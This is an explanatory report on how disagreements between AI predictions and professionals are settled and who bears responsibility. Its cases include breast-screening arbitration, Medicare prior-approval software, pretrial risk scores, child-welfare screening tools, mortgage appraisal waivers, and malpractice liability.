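Many breast screening programs already have a procedure for settling disagreements because two people read each mammogram. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), the second reader may or may not see the first one's decision. An arbitration panel reviews cases where the readers disagree and, in some programs, every suspected cancer. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how AI can replace the second reader, sort scans by risk, or act as an adviser by marking suspicious areas while radiologists read.

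Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used real arbiters to test AI as a replacement for the second reader. They took mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centers and replaced the original second reader's decisions with a Google AI's. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated the 8,732 disputed cases from both the original and the AI version.

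After arbitration, the AI version caught 49.2% of cancers and the original caught 48.0%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that emerged over the next three years. The AI version correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer and the original cleared 96.5%. The AI version was at least about as accurate and required 46% fewer initial readings by people, even though the AI could not process 8.7% of the women's scans.

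Extra arbitration took up some of the time saved on reading. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the center that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the center that arbitrated every suspected cancer. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an initial reading, total reading time still fell by 36% at the first center and 44% at the second. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), simulations on old records may underestimate the extra arbitration. The increases in London, however, were broadly in line with earlier simulations.

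Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later caused symptoms between screenings, about twice the 15.4% that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration, the shares were 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% with two human readers. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, but they also dismissed 2,307 of its false alarms, about 25 for each of those women.

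The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of those 93 cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI had correctly flagged cancer but marked only the wrong place. Arbiters who found nothing there had good grounds for overruling it. Unlike Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers, the arbiters here knew what the first reader and the AI had decided, and they often had the woman's earlier scans. They therefore had more information but were not independent.

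*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women at a Scottish service whose scans went through the usual double reading while an AI assessed them in the background. Staff saw the AI's result only if it had flagged a scan they had cleared, which happened 1,345 times. Two or three arbiters reviewed each of these scans, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the women with these 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration.

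Reviewers found one extra cancer for every 122 reviews, though 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The service could recover the time by using the AI as second reader whenever it and the first reader both flagged nothing. In simulations that combined the two changes, the number of human readings fell by 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three. The researchers don't yet know which cancers everyone missed, because the three-year follow-up is incomplete.

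*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI used in Germany issued 2,233 alerts contradicting a radiologist's reading. The radiologist who had made the reading decided whether to accept the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women had cancer. Conflicts in which only the AI flagged the scan therefore led to a cancer diagnosis about once in 11 cases, compared with about once in 400 when only the radiologists did. An understaffed program could reasonably spend more time on the first kind of conflict, although skipping the second kind would have missed 20 cancers.

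The much larger EDITH trial started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites in the UK, according to Xinhua, the Chinese news agency. At least one radiologist will still read every scan. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its length as three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

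### Asking several AIs

Clients who can't afford a second professional can consult more than one AI for almost nothing. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether this helps. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and answered again. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time, and people were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

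In two of the tasks, participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, the typical participant reached 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no clear difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

If the AIs' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The researchers built all the AIs for a task from the same 500 training cases, so their errors probably overlapped, which would make these figures too high. People who saw five opinions did not clearly benefit from the extra two.

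People tended to follow AIs that agreed with one another, even when the AIs were wrong. In the income task with three AIs, people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84% of the time when all three AIs agreed and 44% when only two did. When these people had been right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time if all three AIs agreed and 60% if only two did. With five AIs, advice improved accuracy when four agreed but not when they split three to two.

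### Averaging a cost or energy figure

The procedures above need a third vote because there is no middle option between yes and no on a question such as whether to operate. If the two opinions are given as probabilities, they can be averaged, but somebody must still decide what risk justifies acting.

Costs are different because the couple can set aside any amount, and a small miss does less harm than a large one. Suppose their architect had priced the job at $450,000 before seeing the model's estimate of $412,300. The average is $431,150. If the final bill is $430,000, the architect is $20,000 too high, the model is $17,700 too low, and the average is off by $1,150. If the bill is $470,000, both estimates are too low, and the average is off by $38,850, halfway between their errors of $20,000 and $57,700. The error of the average is never larger than the midpoint of the two errors, and it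 is smaller whenever the bill falls between the estimates.

People who pick among opinions rarely beat a plain average, according to research that Tsuchiya and Baba cite. Averaging helps more when the errors are less correlated. If the architect and the model both typically miss by $50,000 and their errors are independent, the average typically misses by about $35,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it typically misses by about $43,000. Averaging does not reduce a bias that they share. If both assume too much heat loss through old walls, the average of their energy estimates will be too high.

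A plain average can also be less accurate than the better source alone. If the model typically misses by only $25,000, the average misses by about $28,000. The formula for the best weight gives the model 0.8, which brings the typical miss down to about $22,000, but the couple need a record of both sources' past errors to calculate that weight.

Before averaging, the couple should ask why the two figures differ. Most of the $37,700 gap might come from one item, such as rebuilding the damp north wall, which the architect included and the model did not. In that case, the bill will probably land near one of the two figures rather than near their average of $431,150. A builder can open up the plaster to check whether the wall needs rebuilding.

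## Who prevails when a prediction in use contradicts the professional

The couple can have a builder open up the damp wall because nobody has decided in advance whose figure counts. Insurers, courts, child welfare agencies and mortgage lenders have usually decided already. Their rules nearly always let a person override the model, but in practice the result depends heavily on what happens if nobody objects and on how much trouble and delay an objection causes.

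### A predicted discharge date

Older Americans can get Medicare, the federal health insurance program, from the government or through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a bad fall, a member of a private plan may need weeks in a rehabilitation facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days the patient will need by comparing them with about six million other patients in a database.

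*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, takes much of his account from the family's lawsuit and from reporting by the news site STAT.

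According to that reporting, naviHealth set a 2023 target in internal documents of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target probably applied to averages, so a case manager could allow one patient extra time by shortening another's stay. But no forecast of recovery is likely to be that accurate, so staff could meet the target only by making stays fit the forecast. The records would then show patients leaving close to the predicted day, and an auditor would conclude that the tool predicted well.

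When the family sued in November 2023, UnitedHealth told reporters that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. It described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said its coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. The family's and the company's accounts could both be partly true. A doctor may sign every refusal, while the case manager who prepares the file has a strong reason to end the stay on the predicted date.

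The complaint alleges that patients who appealed got about 90% of these refusals reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the tool's error rate, though many people have since quoted it as that. At these rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800. If one in ten of those were wrong, about 9,980 patients would wrongly lose coverage and never get it back, about 55 times as many as would win on appeal.

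The pattern is similar across all of Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that in 2023 private plans decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval and refused 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals reversed roughly one refusal in ten.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims against UnitedHealth but let them pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in the trade publication Becker's, these claims rest on the plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families therefore need to prove that the tool made the decisions instead of the clinicians, but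 not that it was inaccurate.

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. On March 9, 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the documents include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment.

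UnitedHealth then tried to add a defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The families objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The court allowed the defense on September 1, according to U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and gave the families until October 14 to name their experts. By then, nearly three years after the families sued, the court had not yet decided whether they could represent other members or whether the tool had overruled anyone's doctor.

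Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna is being sued over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches at about one per second. If that is accurate, a physician formally made each decision but could not have read the patient's record.

### Medicare's experiment with advance approval

Government-run Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On January 1, 2026, it began a six-year pilot of prior approval, known as WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests and are encouraged to use AI.

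Under its WISeR model, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lets software approve a request but requires a clinician to review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says automatic approval is the aim "wherever possible." Requiring clinician review is a sensible safeguard if the software mostly errs by refusing too much, although the clinician works for the contractor and may see the software's conclusion first.

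A treating doctor who disagrees with a refusal of advance approval can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also skip advance approval, but then the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and if the claim is refused, the doctor or the patient may have to pay the bill. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Medicare also doesn't pay a claim that follows a refused request, although doctors and patients can appeal. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, says in *WISeR Common Questions and Answers* that a practice that disagrees with a refusal can also choose not to provide the service.

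The best available evidence on how often clinicians change the first result comes from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), quoting *The Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first. This high rate suggests that they were exercising real judgment, and also that the first step stopped many requests that met the rules, perhaps because of missing paperwork. The figures cover one state for a short period.

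The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing CMS. It reports that Washington's contractor, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and another company together refused more than 20,000. Nobody outside the program can tell how many of those refusals were right. In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) was still asking CMS for the numbers of approvals and refusals and the appeal rate in each state. EFF also notes that the public knows little about the software. In a slide presentation, Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), the Ohio contractor says it adjusted its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, which is closer to a search tool than to a forecast like nH Predict's.

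### What a refusal is worth

Contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* limits this incentive. A contractor is paid only once per patient for a given service, must cover the cost of every resubmission, and earns nothing if the doctor overturns the refusal by resubmitting or appealing. CMS also audits decisions and lowers the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate. But according to EFF, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

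In an invented example, a contractor earns $100 for each refusal that stands. It earns $100,000 by correctly refusing 1,000 requests, but it also refuses 300 that it should have approved. Doctors get 40% of these wrong refusals overturned, so 180 stand and bring in another $18,000. If CMS cuts the contractor's pay by 10% for inaccuracy, it still receives $106,200, more than it would have earned by being right every time. The example leaves out the cost of the extra reviews and the risk that CMS will withhold all payment or end the contract, which may matter more to a company that hopes to stay in the program. The incentive also depends on how many doctors give up. If they got 80% of the wrong refusals overturned, the contractor would receive $95,400 after the same cut, less than if it had made no wrong refusals.

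CMS says the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies. It also argues that patients benefit from avoiding procedures that may cause pain, bleeding or infection without helping them. It plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the criteria.

In the first months, CMS found fault with its contractors. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters the agency sent to four of the six. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" and its blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters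 don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

### The patients who wait

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived to find that he needed approval first. He drove back about a month later and got the injection, and the two trips took ten hours of driving in total. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone.

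In a survey by the state's hospital association, published by Senator Cantwell's office, Washington hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now take four to eight. The comparison is rough because the report describes the two weeks both as the time to approve a procedure and as the time to complete it. The 16 hospitals that answered also have an interest in ending the pilot. Still, delays alone can decide a disagreement, because a patient who gives up after six weeks goes without the treatment even if the contractor would have approved it in week seven.

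Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped recommending services that required extra work, which leaves no refusal to count or appeal.

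GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it, rejecting the government's argument that its notice was only guidance. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The pilot was still running in early December.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has far more freedom than a case manager with a 1% target. In many American courts, the judge sees a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge can reject on the spot.

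In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether judges made better decisions when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. A strict judge and a lenient one therefore see similar defendants, and the behavior of the extra people the lenient judge releases gives an idea of what the strict judge's detainees would have done.

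In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking details of a case. This resembles Meehl's "broken leg" example, in which a rare fact justifies ignoring a formula. Most judges apparently thought they had such a fact when they didn't.

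Even so, courts should not necessarily let the score decide. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw the score. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following it automatically would generally have led to worse ones. The two studies used different tools, judges and measures of success, so findings about the value of overrides in one court may not apply in another.

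A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low and moderate risk scores, but judges could override it by giving a brief reason. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. After an override, defendants had to wait in jail for a lawyer to challenge the decision.

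### Call screeners and faulty scores

The best-known case of staff resisting a model when it was wrong comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls reporting possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

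A technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs for a time, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural test by recalculating the correct scores afterward. Screeners, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it meant going to a supervisor.

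The screeners did much better than the students in the flight simulator, who followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. One likely reason is that the screeners had their own evidence, because they had just spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. But the study measured whether staff followed the scores, not whether children were safer as a result.

Later research supports leaving the screeners some discretion. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was about 9 percentage points with screeners deciding, and would have been about 20 if the county had followed the tool alone. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomized whether screening teams elsewhere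 could see a score, and found about 30% fewer hospital visits for child injuries when they could. The teams did not simply follow the scores, so the scores may have helped by freeing them to focus on the details of the call.

Parents can do little about the score itself. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Allegheny County did not let families or their lawyers see it. They can contest a removal in court, but only after the investigation that the score helped to start.

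### Home valuations without an appraiser

In US mortgage lending, software often replaces the professional, so there is no judgment for it to contradict. Lenders traditionally hired a licensed appraiser to visit a home and confirm that it was worth enough to secure the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of US mortgages, now waive this step for many loans. The lender enters the price and the address, and the company's software compares the price with its records of earlier appraisals and sales. If the price looks plausible, the lender can skip the appraisal. In early 2025, the two companies raised the limit for these waivers on home purchases from loans of 80% of the price to 90%.

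Appraisers don't often disagree with the sale price, which makes waiving an appraisal less of a loss. Paul Calem, Lauren Lambie-Hanson and Leonard Nakamura (2015), in *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, found that more than 90% of appraisals came in at or above the price that buyer and seller had agreed. Appraisers normally know that price before they start, so their opinion is rarely independent. A visit can still reveal things a database can't, such as a roof that failed last winter. For some loans, the companies therefore require someone to inspect the house and record its condition, but not to estimate its value.

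A low appraisal matters to a buyer because the lender bases the loan on the lower of the price and the appraised value. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $500,000 for a house and plans to borrow 90%, so she needs $50,000 of her own. If the appraiser values the house at $480,000, she can borrow only $432,000 and needs $68,000. She can find the extra $18,000, withdraw if her contract allows it, or use the appraisal to bargain for a lower price. With an appraisal waiver, she needs only $50,000, but she gets no warning that she may be overpaying.

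When an appraisal does take place, Fannie Mae's model, Collateral Underwriter, gives it a risk score from 1 to 5 and flags features such as a value that looks too high. The score doesn't replace the appraiser's figure. The lender has to decide whether to question the figure, and the appraiser can defend or correct it. But a low enough score generally protects the lender from later demands by Fannie Mae over the home's value. Lenders therefore have a reason to prefer appraisals with low scores, and appraisers depend on lenders for work. Homeowners who think an appraisal is too low can ask the lender to have it reconsidered, but they need evidence, such as sales of similar homes that the appraiser missed.

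### Who has to act

The systems differ in what happens to a case when everyone leaves the first answer alone.

| System | Result if nobody objects | Who has to act to change it | Who bears the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the lawsuit describes it | Insurer stops paying near the predicted date | Patient or family | Patient, who pays or leaves |
| Medicare pilot, after a refusal | Medicare doesn't pay | Treating doctor | Patient |
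| Kentucky's pretrial scores, low and moderate risk | Release without money bail | Judge, with a brief reason | Defendant, if the judge overrides |
| Allegheny County, highest scores | County investigates | Screener, with a supervisor's approval | Family |
| Mortgage waiver | No appraisal | Buyer or lender | Buyer |

Judges overrode Kentucky's default often enough to weaken the reform, while patients almost never appealed decisions to end their rehabilitation. Better reasons on the judges' part are unlikely to explain the difference. A judge could override the default in a single sentence and lost nothing by doing so, whereas a 91-year-old with a broken leg had to file an appeal while the bills for his care mounted.

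Regulators could shift the burden of waiting from patients to insurers. An insurer that had to keep paying until it won the appeal would want appeals to finish quickly, but it would also pay for unnecessary days whenever its refusal was right, and every patient would have a reason to appeal. A narrower rule for the Medicare pilot would treat any request as approved once the contractor missed its three-day limit. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Under this rule, that patient's wait would have ended on the third day, and the contractor would have lost its chance of a payment.

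Ohio nearly tried this by accident. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was. Doctors there still complained of long waits. One reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes with a decision, and canceling patients' operations in the meantime.

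## Who answers when a prediction turns out wrong

A patient can appeal when Medicare refuses to pay, but a client who acts on a wrong prediction has to find someone who is legally responsible for it. Suppose the couple planning the renovation borrow enough to cover the predicted $412,300, and the final bill is $480,000. The company behind the model will probably point to terms of use like those of Dr. A.I., the Alexa health tool, which offered its answers only as information. The architect who said "within budget" had no such terms, but she doesn't owe the couple the difference just because she was wrong.

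### Reasonable care, guarantees and careless statements

The rules differ by country, and in the United States by state, but a professional normally owes the client reasonable care, not a particular result. A court asks whether a competent member of the same profession could have acted the same way. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), an article on malpractice law by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, quotes a US appeals court's 1972 explanation of why a bad outcome doesn't prove malpractice: in most situations, "the best medical treatment in the world cannot provide an absolute ..."

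*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the 1957 test by which English courts judge doctors. The test comes from the case of a patient who was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the staff had neither given him relaxant drugs nor held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to do either. The hospital was not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what its staff had done. In 1997, the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a whole profession can be negligent if its usual practice makes no sense.

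A professional who promises a specific result can be held to that promise. In a New Hampshire case from 1929, a surgeon had promised a patient a "hundred per cent good hand" before a skin graft that made the hand worse. The court enforced the promise and set the damages at the difference in value between the promised hand and the one the patient got. Courts rarely treat a professional's words as a promise of a result. In 1986, the English Court of Appeal decided that a surgeon who had described a vasectomy as irreversible had not guaranteed that it would be. He still had to pay damages because he had carelessly failed to warn the couple that fertility could return. An assurance like "the operation should go well" is therefore almost never a guarantee, but a professional who gives one can still be liable for carelessly leaving out a warning.

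Careless statements can also create liability without a contract, which lawyers call negligent misstatement. The leading English case, from 1963, concerned a bank that vouched for a company's finances to an advertising agency, which then lost money on the company. The House of Lords said that someone who gives information carelessly can be liable to a person who reasonably relies on it. However, the bank owed nothing because it had stated in writing that it took no responsibility.

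A disclaimer doesn't always prevent liability. In 1989, the same court heard the case of a woman who had bought a house after reading a valuation that her lender had commissioned. An earlier owner had removed the structure below a chimney, and the surveyor hadn't checked whether the chimney still had support. It later collapsed. The surveyor's report contained a disclaimer, but the judges decided that enforcing it against an ordinary home buyer was unfair. A court could take the same view of a disclaimer in a cost model's terms of use. The couple would first have to show that the company had taken responsibility for a figure about their house, and that the error came from carelessness rather than the ordinary scatter of a model's predictions.

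If the couple rely on the number instead of the architect's word, they can measure the error to the dollar but will probably have nobody to claim against. They also lose the protection of someone with a duty to notice the damp wall and warn them.

### Why the professional usually answers for the software

When a professional uses a model and a client is injured, the client usually has a better claim against the professional than against the model's developer. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, an article on US law, manufacturers are generally liable for defective products, but courts and legislatures have been reluctant to extend that rule to software. Courts have ruled inconsistently. One dismissed a patient's claim against the maker of a surgical robot because he couldn't show how its error messages had caused his injuries. Another upheld a jury award against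 a developer whose software had made a catheter keep burning heart tissue.

A revised European Union product liability directive, due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic program but not a couple whose renovation went over budget.

Doctors can't easily pass the blame for a wrong prediction to someone else. Courts have let patients sue professionals who relied on mistaken medical literature or on an intake form that left out a question, and have seldom excused a doctor because a technician or manufacturer made the error. A hospital can be liable for its doctors' mistakes and perhaps for failing to vet an AI system. For example, a hospital that serves mainly elderly patients might buy a program for treating high blood pressure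 that was built from the records of young, healthy people.

Medical Economics (2025) reports that contracts between hospitals and vendors can shift liability long before a case reaches court. It also describes focus groups in which 18 surgeons from the US and the EU generally accepted that final responsibility stays with them even when they use AI.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI

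A professional can err by following a bad prediction or rejecting a good one. To find out which error people punish more, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice cases, one about a missed brain bleed and one about a missed abnormality in the chest, in a study published in *NEJM AI*. They randomly varied what participants learned about an AI that had read the same scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed case.

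| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and a stated share of its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. Support for the radiologist was nearly 20 percentage points lower when an AI had caught the bleed than when no AI was used, and only slightly higher when an AI had missed it. Telling participants how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong helped the radiologist more, perhaps because it reminded them that scans are hard to read. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right.

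*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same research group, in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the participants given the single-reading version, 74.7% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 52.9% of those given the double-reading version. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

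*Nature Health* published the study in March 2026. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows yet whether a double reading also protects a radiologist when the AI misses something.

The two experiments suggest how a doctor's legal interest can diverge from the patient's. Suppose a doctor has to choose between an AI's recommendation, which she thinks will harm 9% of such patients, and her own, which she thinks will harm 7%. Assume that every harmed patient sues and that jurors treat all errors as they treated the brain bleed. If she follows the AI and is wrong, she loses 50% of the time, so her risk of losing a lawsuit is 9% × 50% = 4.5%. If she rejects its advice and is wrong, she loses 75% of the time, for a risk of 7% × 75% = 5.3%. Following the AI is therefore legally safer for her, even though she expects it to harm more patients. If she had recorded her own judgment before seeing the AI's,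 her risk from rejecting its advice would fall to 7% × 53% = 3.7%, making her own recommendation both legally safer and, by her estimate, better for patients.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird says that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with an AI, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result. Rejecting a warning leads to a lawsuit only when the warning turns out to be right, so the London arbiters who correctly dismissed an AI's false alarms would never have to defend those decisions to a jury.

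*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on treatment instead of diagnosis. In it, 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

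| | AI recommended the standard dose | AI recommended five times the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepted the advice | 5.77 | 5.09 |
| Doctor rejected the advice | 3.87 | 4.55 |

Participants cared whether the doctor gave standard treatment and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. They gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard treatment. More surprisingly, when the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated the doctor who rejected it and gave standard care lower than the doctor who gave five times as much.

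These participants answered alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. About a third of the people in the chemotherapy study failed comprehension questions about the story, although the results were similar when the researchers included them. The experiments are better evidence that rejecting a correct AI looks bad than they are of how often a doctor would lose a lawsuit.

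### Whether the law will push professionals to defer

Froomkin and colleagues predicted this pressure before anyone had tested it on jurors. They start from the rule that a doctor must do what competent colleagues would do, a standard that changes with technology. An MRI machine can cost $3 million, yet not using one would be malpractice in many cases. A diagnostic program should spread faster, because a clinic can send its scans to a computer anywhere and the cost per patient is low. Once such a program is proven to outperform doctors, a hospital without one will struggle to defend a missed diagnosis.

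The same logic applies to a doctor who has the program and overrules it. If she is wrong, the patient's lawyer can point out that the more reliable source was right. If she follows the program and it is wrong, the patient will find it hard to prove that she should have known better. Froomkin and colleagues cite a similar pattern in aviation, where a court may infer negligence from a pilot's decision to switch off the autopilot in a crisis.

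The main long-term worry is that if doctors stop overruling a diagnostic program, fewer of them will learn to diagnose, and the records used to train the next version will contain mostly the program's own diagnoses. A consistent error could then go unnoticed, because no doctor would have acted on a different diagnosis.

They considered a rule that would make overruling the program malpractice only if the doctor was grossly negligent, but rejected it because it would encourage too many bad overrides. They prefer a legal standard that requires both the program and meaningful review by a doctor, though they admit that "meaningful" is vague and that the arrangement would be expensive. The standard would also need some way to tell whether a doctor had reviewed a case or just signed off on it, which is the issue in the lawsuit over Cigna's refusal of claims in batches.

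Price and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *JAMA* in 2019. They expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defense "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations," HealthExec reports. Under current law, a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the software recommends. They concluded that the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. That would push doctors to give good predictions too little weight, the opposite of what Froomkin and colleagues fear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, gave the same advice in *Medical Economics* in 2025, but added that jurors may come to see following an AI as the reasonable choice.

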